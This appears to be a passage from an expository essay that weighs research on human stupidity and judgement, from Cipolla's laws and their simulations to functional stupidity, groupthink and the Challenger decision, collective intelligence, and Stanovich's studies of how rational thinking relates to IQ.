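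Read literally, Cipolla's laws are inconsistent. Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira (2014) point out in *Testing Carlo Cipolla's Laws of Human Stupidity with Agent-Based Modeling* that the first two laws imply that stupid people are an overwhelming majority of every group. Cipolla also insists that the share of stupid people is exactly the same in small groups as in large ones, but a committee of three can only have none, a third, two-thirds or all of its members stupid. And if people inherit what he calls "the gene of stupidity", then having stupid parents helps to predict stupidity, although the second law rules out any such predictor.

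In experiments on cooperation, some people pay to punish those who have behaved well. Researchers call this antisocial punishment. *The cost of noise* describes it as mutually harmful and hence irrational, so it would fit Cipolla's definition of stupidity. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied it in 16 comparable groups around the world, using a game in which each contribution costs the giver but benefits the group. In some places people punished generous contributors as much as stingy ones, while in others they punished only the stingy ones. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

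Bone and colleagues found a similar difference between two countries. Players in the United States seldom punished partners who had not stolen from them. Players in India punished honest partners as readily as thieves, unless the theft had left the player poorer than the thief. The Indian sample was much smaller, with 176 people deciding whether to punish, compared with 962 in the United States. Some of these players may also have been bandits, since they may have valued the 20 cents they gained relative to a partner by paying 10 cents to take away 30. Even so, such large differences between places are hard to reconcile with a constant σ and favour Bonhoeffer's view.

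If the second law were true, a high IQ would give no protection against stupidity of this kind. Cipolla's essay provides no evidence either way, because he never measured anyone's intelligence or stupidity.

Cipolla's definition also works without his claim that stupid people form a fixed class. Livraghi (1996), in *The Power of Stupidity*, proposes that everyone has a factor of stupidity, which is always larger than they suppose. He sent the idea to Cipolla, who answered roughly "why not, maybe". *The destructive effect of human stupidty* (2020) makes the same change in a mathematical model, treating stupidity as an occasional lapse and the other three types as lasting traits.

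### Simulations of the laws

If stupid people harm themselves or gain nothing, natural selection should have reduced their numbers long ago. Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira used a computer simulation to find out what conditions they would need to survive. They started with 1,000 agents, each with 100 units of wealth and an inherited tendency to help or harm itself and others. In each of a million rounds, one agent chosen at random acted on another, and the program adjusted the wealth of both. Agents died when their wealth fell below zero and divided in two when it passed 200.

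The researchers tried 72 combinations of assumptions, and eight produced a stupid majority. Seven of those eight started with a population biased towards stupid or harmful agents. Only one of the 24 combinations with a neutral start produced a stupid majority, and it required that agents could defend themselves against bandits but not against stupid agents, and that stupid agents suffered less than others from the same blow. It also required the program to share any overall gain or loss among all the agents, so that total wealth stayed the same.

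Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira call this combination a promising first approximation of Cipolla's laws, but it supports them only weakly. Making stupid agents tougher assumes much of what needed explaining, and the researchers give no independent evidence that stupid people are tougher. Holding total wealth constant also means that stupidity cannot make the whole society poorer, which is the harm Cipolla blamed on it.

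In *Cipolla's game*, Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman (2019) tested that harm more directly. Each player's payoff is what their own strategy gives them plus what the other player's strategy gives them or takes away. Intelligent players give 1 to themselves and 1 to the other. In the main runs, bandits give themselves 1.2 and take 1 from the other. Two intelligent players therefore get 2 each and two bandits get 0.2 each, but a bandit who meets an intelligent player gets 2.2 and leaves the other with nothing. When anyone can meet anyone, bandits take over completely, because all players receive the same from others on average and bandits give themselves the most.

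The researchers then put 100,000 players on a network, gave each of them eight neighbours and had them copy whichever neighbour was doing best. Intelligent players could now survive in clusters where they mostly met one another. Stupid players lowered both their own payoff and the other player's by at least 1. When they could copy successful neighbours like everyone else, they died out, but in many runs starting with more of them left the population richer at the end, because they separated the intelligent players from the bandits while the clusters formed. When stupid players never changed their behaviour, having more of them made the population poorer.

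Kuperman and colleagues conclude that stupid players are more dangerous than bandits, as Cipolla's fifth law holds. They acknowledge that part of this result is trivial, because players who always destroy wealth will leave less of it. Their bandits are also unusually mild, since each gains at least 1.1 for every 1 the victim loses and so adds to total wealth. Cipolla thought most bandits cause losses greater than their gains. A population that included his example of generals who seek medals might well lose more to its bandits than to its stupid members.

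## Stupidity in organisations and groups

Suppose five managers on a committee privately doubt a plan, but each thinks the other four support it. Nobody objects, and the committee approves something every member would have rejected alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The committee has judged worse than its members, though none of them has become less intelligent. Golob would trace a group's failures to the concepts it has inherited, but the management researchers Mats Alvesson and André Spicer look at what organisations reward.

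Alvesson and Spicer (2012), in *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations*, were arguing against a common view in their field, that companies succeed by making full use of their employees' intelligence. They think companies also benefit when employees use it only within narrow limits, and they call this functional stupidity. In their account, people stop doing three things:

- They stop questioning assumptions. A manager in one study of corporate life said that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".
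- They stop asking for reasons, or giving them. A company adopts a new practice because its competitors have, and nobody asks whether it works.
- They stop thinking about ends as well as means. An accountant may take great care over reducing a business to figures without considering what the figures leave out or what harm might come from using them.

None of this requires low intelligence. The accountant may be brilliant with figures, and Alvesson and Spicer say that people with high IQs are not immune.

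Managers encourage the habit, often with help from consultants and colleagues. Some tell people not to look into awkward facts. One advertising director advised his copywriters never to visit the factories that made the products, because knowing the truth would make the advertisements harder to write. Others limit what people may discuss. An IT consultancy allowed its staff to criticise only if they also proposed a solution, which silences anyone who has noticed a problem but cannot solve it. A company can also praise quick action so much that careful thought looks like weakness, or promote the idea that followers should leave the thinking to their leader.

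Employees then suppress many of their own doubts. Consultants at a large firm liked to say that its career system rewarded merit. When they saw it work arbitrarily, they treated the case as an exception and reminded themselves how rigorous the official procedures were.

Not asking questions helps both employees and firms in the short run. An employee who never asks whether a project is worthwhile has more energy for finishing it, feels surer of herself and gets on better with her boss. The firm saves time on explanations and avoids questions it could not have answered. People who win promotion without asking questions then have little reason to start. The harm comes later, when the gap between what everybody says and what is happening becomes too wide to ignore. Alvesson and Spicer give the example of banks before the 2008 crisis, where people were unwilling to raise doubts about risky investments.

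The third premise of the argument for the guarantee, that people use their ability when it matters, looks especially weak in organisations. Paulos had every reason to look for his own mistake, but an ambitious employee may have good reasons not to look for her firm's mistakes. Her silence can be instrumentally rational for her even when it leads to a bad decision for everyone else.

### What the theory lacks

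Alvesson and Spicer collected no new data. They illustrate the theory with earlier case studies, several of them Alvesson's own. Butler, in *Functional stupidity*, complains that they generalise through phrases such as "in many instances" and "in some cases". The examples show that companies sometimes discourage questions, but not how often this happens or that firms which do it run more smoothly than firms which don't. Alvesson and Spicer also offer no measurements of how much protection intelligence gives.

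The concept is also loose. It covers both inability and unwillingness to think, so it applies both to an employee who cannot see a flaw in a plan and to one who could see it but prefers not to look. Butler also finds Alvesson and Spicer inconsistent, because they first say that functional stupidity brings both benefits and harm but later attribute the harm to an excess of it. They advise managers to cultivate some and guard against too much, without saying how much is too much. Butler thinks this turns a critical idea into a management buzzword. *Fortune* magazine reported that stupidity "boosted productivity", although Alvesson and Spicer had never measured productivity.

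This makes the theory hard to falsify. When staff ask few questions, their stupidity can be called functional if the firm prospers and excessive if it collapses. For a fair test, researchers would have to measure how often staff question decisions, and do so before anyone knows how the firm has fared. Such a test is possible, since Alvesson and Spicer suggest interviewing employees about their doubts and whether they ask for reasons.

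Staff may also comply while seeing clearly what is wrong. Alvesson and Spicer accept that some employees follow the official line only outwardly. Paulsen, in *Slipping into functional stupidity*, goes further, drawing on fieldwork at the Swedish Public Employment Service. He treats functional stupidity as a passing state that people enter to endure long hours of work they would rather not do, and can reflect on afterwards. He distinguishes ten rationales that reflective employees use to justify going along. If these employees are typical, staff who go along keep their judgement intact but do not voice it within the organisation.

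The remedy depends on whether more employees keep quiet about their doubts or have persuaded themselves that there is nothing to doubt. In Cass Business School's *Professor André Spicer on 'functional stupidity'*, Spicer recommends appointing a devil's advocate to raise questions rather than offer solutions, and holding "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine before a project starts that it has failed and ask why. Both should work well on employees who keep quiet about their doubts, but will probably do less for those who have persuaded themselves out of having any.

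### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis had already proposed a more specific theory in 1971 to explain disastrous decisions by American presidents and their advisers, such as John F. Kennedy's support for the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Janis argued that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the plan, which he called groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that he compared four such fiascoes with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and his advisers appear on both lists. They can hardly have become much more intelligent in the eighteen months between the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, so Janis looked for the difference in how they worked together.

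The main condition for groupthink in Janis's theory is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Cohesion is not enough by itself. The group must also have faults in its organisation, such as isolation from outsiders or a leader who pushes a favourite option, and it must be under stress. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, lists the eight symptoms that Janis expected to follow:

1. an illusion of invulnerability
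2. rationalisations that explain away warnings
3. belief in the group's own morality
4. stereotyped views of opponents
5. pressure on dissenters
6. self-censorship
7. an illusion that everyone agrees
8. self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out

In groupthink, a group considers few options, makes little use of experts and has no plan for failure. Five managers who each hide their doubts show two of the symptoms, self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, but Janis insisted that a case counts as groupthink only if practically all the symptoms are present, along with the conditions that lead to it and the faulty decision-making that results.

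Researchers have tested the theory by re-examining historical cases and by giving groups of volunteers a decision to make. Esser reviewed both kinds of study, with these results for the main conditions:

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Did not predict groupthink in two systematic comparisons | Little or no effect, and in some studies less self-censorship, not more |
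| A leader who pushes a view | Among the better predictors | Fairly consistent support: groups mention fewer facts and usually consider fewer options |
| No methodical procedure | Some support | Some support in three studies out of four |
| Isolation from outsiders | Among the better predictors | One study: poorer decisions, but more use of experts |
| Stress and threat | Did not predict groupthink in the same two comparisons | Some support |

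The condition that Janis considered most important therefore had the weakest support. Esser notes that this may be because experimenters often created "cohesion" by telling strangers that their personalities matched, which is very different from the loyalty of a president's inner circle. But a later experiment also gave the model little support. Aldag reports that when Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000, two came out as Janis expected and seven went significantly in the opposite direction.

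The historical evidence looks better, but researchers usually chose the cases because the decisions had turned out badly, and someone who knows that a decision failed can easily find signs of groupthink in the record. Aldag complains that some writers now use the word for any group process that precedes a bad outcome, which makes the theory true by definition. The best answer so far is a study of 19 international crises by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth. They scored the process behind each American decision separately from its results, and found that decisions with more faults in the process turned out worse. This supports the view that careful procedure matters, but it does not show that cohesion or a wish for agreement caused the faults.

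The evidence is strongest for the effect of leaders. In one experiment that Esser reviewed, groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early tended to accept it, although the members agreed with it less in private. Clark McCauley found the same pattern in two of Janis's cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and concluded that advisers had agreed in public without being convinced. In this respect, the advisers were more like Paulsen's employees than the believers Bonhoeffer described.

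### Whether clever members make a clever group

A defender of the guarantee could accept all this and still expect groups of more intelligent people to do better on the whole. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), with 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, just as individuals do. A single factor accounted for 43% of the differences between groups in the first study and 44% in the second. Woolley and colleagues called it *c*, by analogy with *g*.

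A group's *c* was only weakly related to its members' intelligence, correlating at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest score. At 0.15, of two groups, the one with the higher average would have the higher *c* about 55 times in 100. On a design task, intelligence predicted how well people did alone (0.33), but the members' average did not significantly predict how well groups did (0.18). *c* was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, among the groups that wore devices to record this) and higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Cohesion made no difference, which again goes against Janis, though the members were strangers whom the researchers had grouped at random.

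Other researchers dispute nearly every part of this. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined the available studies and found that performance on further tasks correlated at 0.26 with *c* but only 0.06 with members' average IQ. That seems to favour Woolley, but the IQ figure comes from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses of a much wider literature had put it at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also noticed that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced *c* in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. In one independent project, by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

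*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, *c*. The way members worked together predicted *c* best, followed by their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it left out published studies that used other tests, most of which had conflicting results. In their own experiment, which had only 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. The groups' scores and their members' individual scores both predicted marks on group assignments at university, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47.

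Intelligent members probably do help a group, though modestly, and that matters more here than whether *c* exists. The older estimate of 0.28 rests on far more evidence than the 0.06, and it implies that, of two groups, the one with the higher average IQ would do better about 59 times in 100. This is consistent with the looser claim that intelligence improves the odds, but it does not make average IQ a strong predictor of how well a group does.

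Groups also often judge better than their members. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, had 105 pairs of students answer questions alone and then together. On a set of trick arithmetic problems, individuals averaged 48% and pairs 70%. On matched sets of pattern puzzles, the figures were 69% and 80%. The individual figures average the two members' scores, so a pair could gain just by adopting the better member's answer. The pair must still recognise which answer is better, and that depends on who persuades whom. The paper cites research showing that confident people have more influence on a group's decision, and that overconfident pairs increase their errors more than others. A pair whose more confident member is wrong may well do worse than the other member would have done alone.

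Most of these tasks had correct answers, and nobody's job depended on them. How strangers cooperate on a puzzle is thus poor evidence of what happens when a manager wants one answer and an engineer has reason to give another.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning, letting hot gas escape. The presidential commission that investigated the accident established in detail what people had known beforehand.

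Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and NASA's booster managers knew that hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights. But the shuttle had always come back safely, and both organisations had gradually come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers also knew that cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, they advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had suffered some of the worst damage.

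NASA's managers objected that the data did not prove a link with temperature, since a flight at 75°F had also suffered damage. One asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch. When NASA asked whether anyone on the line had anything to add, the engineers said nothing. The officials with the final say over the launch never learned that Thiokol had at first advised against it.

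Nobody asked that evening for evidence that it was safe to launch. NASA usually expected contractors to prove that their equipment was ready, but the engineers had to prove that it would fail. Nobody asked at what temperatures the rings had come back undamaged, either. The discussion concentrated on the damaged flights, which seemed to be spread over warm and cold days alike. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Even the engineers, who had most of these figures and were trying hard to stop the launch, did not make this comparison.

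Many writers treat Challenger as a classic case of groupthink. Esser and a colleague, Joanne Lindoerfer, found 88 statements in the commission's report that were relevant to the theory. About two-thirds indicated groupthink and a third indicated its absence, and the proportion in favour rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. But two later analyses differed on which symptoms were present, though both used the same report as their main source. One found all eight symptoms, while the other, by Esser, found no illusion of invulnerability, no belief in the group's own morality and no stereotyping of opponents.

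The group also seems to fit Janis's theory poorly. It consisted of a customer and a supplier talking by telephone from three states, and its members disagreed openly for hours. Cohesion explains little of what happened, much less than pressure from people in charge, which is the part of the theory that did best in later tests.

Alvesson and Spicer's account fits the managers better. The managers treated the schedule as given, accepted past success as a reason, and required a full justification from those who wanted to stop but hardly any from those who wanted to go on. The instruction to change hats closely matches Alvesson and Spicer's third element, since it required an expert to set aside whether the rocket was safe and answer a narrower question. It also helped Thiokol in the short run, since the commission concluded that the company had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer.

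The account does not fit the engineers, who questioned assumptions and gave reasons until their own managers overruled them. At the end of the call they complied in silence, although they could see the danger. The account also does not explain why nobody made the comparison with undamaged flights. Able people who badly wanted the right answer made that mistake in reasoning, and neither a devil's advocate nor a braver employee would have corrected it unless somebody had thought to ask for data on the other flights.

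## How closely intelligence and rational thinking are related

The Challenger engineers were capable, but did not notice that they needed to compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks such failures are common among intelligent people. He thinks IQ tests predict them poorly because the questions make it obvious what to work on.

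Stanovich builds on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who from the 1970s documented how people's judgements break the rules of probability and consistent choice. Stanovich and West point out that this research won Kahneman a Nobel Prize in 2002, yet common IQ tests contain none of the problems he and Tversky used. The omission proves little by itself, because IQ tests contain no school history either and still predict examination results well. The dispute is therefore about how strongly performance on IQ tests correlates with avoiding these errors.

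Stanovich expected many exceptions to the link between intelligence and rational thinking. He modelled his term "dysrationalia", which Word Spy traces to 1993, on dyslexia. Dysrational adults reason much worse than their intelligence would suggest, just as dyslexic children read much worse than theirs would suggest.

### What it takes to avoid an error

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has three questions. Most hard puzzles leave people with no idea what to say, but these suggest a wrong answer at once, and the difficulty is in rejecting it. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test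 as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, recall that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, though they could surely do the arithmetic.

Stanovich calls people who settle for the first answer "cognitive misers". Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of a book by Stanovich, West and Toplak, describes what he thinks a person needs in order to do better. She must notice that her intuition might be wrong, know enough to replace it with something better, and be able to hold it back while she works out the new answer. The bat-and-ball problem requires very little knowledge and only a few seconds of effort, so an MIT student who gets it wrong has almost certainly failed to notice that her intuition might be wrong.

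Other problems depend much more on knowledge. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case but wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is he to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the correct one is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive, but so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people, so only about one in 51 people who test positive has the virus. Someone might suspect that 95% is too high but be unable to work out the right answer because nobody has taught her to count the false positives.

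Stanovich calls such knowledge "mindware", a word he borrowed from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. One of his examples, which *A Taxonomy of Bias* retells, is an eminent paediatrician who testified that the odds against two cot deaths in one family were 73 million to one. He had squared the odds for a single death, which is correct only if the two deaths are unrelated, but children in one family share genes and a home. Stanovich attributes the mistake to a gap in the doctor's knowledge of probability. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*, Stanovich thinks that such skills can be taught but that schools do not teach them.

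In this account, intelligence mainly gives people the ability to suppress an intuition. It probably also helps them learn the relevant knowledge if they encounter it. Noticing that an intuition needs checking is more a matter of habit, and intelligent people may have poor habits. Stanovich therefore disputes two premises of the argument that intelligence guarantees sound judgement. He argues that intelligence is only part of the ability to do the tasks that judging involves, and that people who have this ability do not use it if they see no need to.

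The division is less clear in practice. Someone who has learned a rule thoroughly gets the right answer immediately and has no wrong intuition to override. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and others in which people with higher test scores more often gave the right answer as their first response. If clever people practise careful reasoning until it becomes automatic, their intelligence helps them at the stage where Stanovich gives it the smallest role.

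### The biases in the 2008 studies

The strongest evidence for Stanovich's view is in Stanovich and West's *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). In seven studies they found many biases that did not correlate with cognitive ability, and in a further experiment they found four that did. Their subjects were university students, and *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* notes that they measured ability with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The following are some of the biases, with everyday examples.

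| Bias | Example | Weaker in abler students? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction effect | Thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how rare a disease is when reading a test result | No |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | No |
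| Outcome bias | Thinking worse of a surgeon's decision because the patient happened to die | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10, because 8 is more than 1 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on heads 70% of the time, instead of always, when a coin lands heads 70% of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
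| Matching bias | Testing a rule by checking only the things it mentions | Yes |

Framing effects, such as gambling to avoid a loss but not to make the equivalent gain, were also unrelated to ability.

How closely intelligence and rational thinking appear to be related depends a great deal on the design of the experiment. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of a question, and so has no reason to suspect a trick. To measure anchoring, for example, a researcher might ask one group whether a river is longer than 500 miles and another whether it is longer than 3,000, and then ask everybody to estimate its length. If the second group gives higher estimates, the number in the question has influenced them. Stanovich and West say that several of the classic biases are "quite independent of intelligence" when researchers test them this way.

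Their experiment on dangerous cars works on the same principle. Some students read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They then said whether the United States should ban it. Other students read about the Ford Explorer, an American car with the same record, and said whether Germany should ban it. Both versions used the Explorer's real statistics.

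| | German car in the US | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would not allow it on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The 27-percentage-point gap on the first question is large, and it was as large among students with above-average scores as among the others.

Some of the gap may be reasonable. An American student could feel entitled to a firm view on American roads but reluctant to tell Germans how to run theirs, or could care more about the people she drives among. Neither would be an error in reasoning, so there would be less reason to expect intelligence to reduce the gap. The method also can't give individuals a bias score, because each student answers about only one car. Researchers can only compare the size of the gap between more and less able students, and such comparisons easily miss a modest difference. A null result for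 one bias would therefore mean little, although the long list of null results across biases is harder to explain away.

### Why it helps to be told what to ignore

Intelligence does protect against some biases that look very similar. In a standard test of belief bias, people read the premises that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, although the first premise is absurd. The instructions stress that people should suppose the premises are true even if they seem false. More intelligent people do better on tests like this.

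Stanovich's three requirements explain the difference. People given an absurd premise are instructed to accept it, so they don't have to notice the need to do so themselves. They only have to keep the premise in mind while working out what follows from it, and this is where Stanovich thinks intelligence matters most. Students answering the car question are not told to set aside their nationality, and greater intelligence doesn't help those who never think to do so.

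Outside courtrooms, people seldom receive such instructions. Kahneman observed that much of life is like a between-subjects experiment, since people usually see only one version of a question. Paulos, for example, owned WorldCom shares when he read the news about the company, and nobody showed him the same news about a company whose shares he did not own.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between maximal performance, which is what people can do when they know someone is testing them, and typical performance, which is what they do the rest of the time. The two can differ greatly. Toplak and colleagues cite a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers in which a cashier's top speed had very little to do with his or her normal speed. IQ tests measure maximal performance, but people need sound judgement mostly on ordinary days. This is a serious problem for the premise that people use their ability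 when it matters.

### What student samples hide

Critics reasonably object that the subjects in the studies showing low correlations were mostly university students, and that correlations with intelligence are usually lower in a group selected for ability.

A comment under *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, a forum post on these findings, works out from the published SAT scores that the students came from about the upper half of those who take the test. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the sample's spread in intelligence as a fraction of the population's, the correlation in the sample will be

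*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

This assumes that the relationship is linear, with the same scatter everywhere. The upper half of a normal distribution has about 0.6 of the full spread (*u* = 0.6). At that value, a correlation of 0.54 in the population would fall to about 0.36 among the students, and one of 0.20 would fall to about 0.12, which a study could easily miss.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate correlations in the whole population. Stanovich and West report that tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning usually correlate with intelligence at between 0.20 and 0.35. If all of these figures came from samples with 0.6 of the normal spread in intelligence, the correlations in the whole population would be about 0.32 to 0.53. Stanovich and West acknowledge the problem and reply, correctly, that even the corrected figures leave room for large mismatches. But 0.53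 is a much closer relationship than readers of *What Intelligence Tests Miss* might expect. The correction does not change a correlation that is truly zero, so if intelligence made no difference to the car question among students, their narrow range of intelligence alone would not be hiding a strong effect.

Unreliable tests shrink correlations too. If the same person would score quite differently on two halves of a test, chance plays a large part in the result, and chance does not correlate with anything. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that almost every study of how biases fit together has used some tasks with unsatisfactory reliability. One of Burgoyne and colleagues' tests of base-rate neglect had a reliability of only 0.46, against 0.81 for a well-known test of pattern puzzles. Scores on these two tests correlated at 0.33, which would be expected if the abilities behind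 them correlated at 0.54, since 0.54 × √(0.46 × 0.81) is about 0.33.

### Estimates from wider samples

Burgoyne and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech, a selective university, and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had never been to college. Everyone took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality:

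- **Card selection.** Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Which two cards would show whether it is true? Most people rightly pick the A, but many then pick the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back. The right choice is the 7.
- **Conjunction.** People read a description of Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
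- **Stereotypes and base rates.** A sample contains 996 women and 4 men, and a description of someone drawn from it at random sounds like a man. Which is the person more likely to be?
- **Diagnosis.** These are problems like the one about the virus.

Burgoyne and colleagues estimated one factor for what the ability tests had in common and another for what the rationality tests had in common, instead of correlating raw scores. This removes most of the chance variation in individual tests. The two factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse. After the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence, the rationality tests still had something in common, although the researchers acknowledge that similar question formats might account for part of it.

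The result is less informative about rationality in general than it looks. People who did better on everything else did worse on the diagnosis problems, so Burgoyne and colleagues left these out of the factor. The card problems were so difficult that the average score was 0.74 out of 10. The factor was therefore based mostly on the conjunction test and partly on the stereotype test, both of which are about probability.

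Some of the "correct" answers are also debatable. One item describes Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. The official answer is that he lives in a farmhouse, because the sample contains about 332 people in farmhouses for each one in a condo. But if Kurt's description is 300 times as common among people in condos, the two answers are almost equally likely. An able person who thought carefully about this could lose a point.

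### Stanovich's own test

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Toplak published a much broader measure, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART. It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Besides the classic biases, it covers overconfidence, financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracies. The researchers gave it to 350 volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. Its total score correlated at 0.695 with a short intelligence test of analogies, antonyms and word recognition.

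Ritchie (2017), in a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that introduced the test, was astonished that Stanovich had spent years arguing that IQ tests miss rationality, yet his own data showed a strong relationship between the two. Ritchie overstates the variance the two tests share, putting it at over two thirds when a correlation of 0.695 implies 48%. But Ritchie is probably right that a fuller intelligence test would have raised the figure.

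Among 372 university students, scores on a shorter version of the CART correlated with intelligence at only 0.50, although Scattered Thoughts reports that the short and full versions correlate with each other at 0.97. The students' narrower range of intelligence may explain the lower correlation. In a sample with 60% of the full spread, a correlation of 0.695 would fall to 0.50. The match with the students' result is partly luck, because the students reported their own SAT scores, while the people who took the full version took a different intelligence test.

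The researchers reply to Ritchie that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet nobody thinks this makes dyslexia a useless concept. They add that they would not mind if the CART measured only intelligence, because it would do so with questions that plainly matter in life. Teachers and employers might accept such a test more readily than one of obscure words.

Ritchie's other objection, that a new test should predict something IQ does not, is harder to answer. The authors say in their preface that they are not concerned with this. Some evidence suggests that a similar test does predict something extra. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, whose measure of decision-making correlated strongly (0.61) with pattern puzzles, a kind of intelligence test. People who did badly on the measure still reported more bad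 outcomes in their lives, even when the researchers compared people with the same reasoning ability.

The figure of 0.695 may also exaggerate how much intelligence protects people in ordinary life. The CART is meant to measure typical performance, but Scattered Thoughts objects that anyone with a relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. Someone who applies the right formula to a question that is obviously about probability may never think of it when a doctor calls with a test result. The test makes it easy to notice what kind of reasoning is needed, which leaves people with the parts of the task that intelligence helps with most.

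Stanovich now gives intelligence a larger role than his early slogans suggested. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, a recent statement of his position, describes intelligence as one component that helps people avoid biases, but not the only one. Few of his critics would disagree with this claim.

### Whether cognitive reflection is just intelligence

Some researchers go further than Ritchie and deny that a separate ability exists. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022) combined studies of problems like the bat and ball, with up to 44 samples and 20,307 people in a single analysis. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the differences in people's scores. The analysis found no evidence of a separate factor for reflection, and the results were similar for versions of the problems that use words instead of numbers.

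The psychologist Timothy Bates reached the same conclusion by studying twins. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that Bates analysed the scores of 1,570 twins from Brisbane on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and patterns. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait in which identical twins are much more alike is probably partly genetic. Scores on the reflection test and on the other tests were both strongly heritable, and much of the overlap between them was also genetic. Adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the model, and Bates called the reflection test "a great little IQ test".

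These findings seriously weaken the case for using the bat-and-ball problem as a sign of something that IQ tests miss. They do less damage to Stanovich's wider claim, because both concern a single kind of test, with few questions, that people knew was a test. They don't show whether clever people notice the framing of a choice that nobody has presented as a problem.

They also have to be reconciled with an earlier study by Toplak and colleagues, in which the reflection test predicted performance on a wide range of bias tasks better than measures of intelligence did. The test still added considerable predictive power after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Toplak and colleagues think this is because it measures whether people accept a tempting answer, which ordinary IQ questions do not offer.

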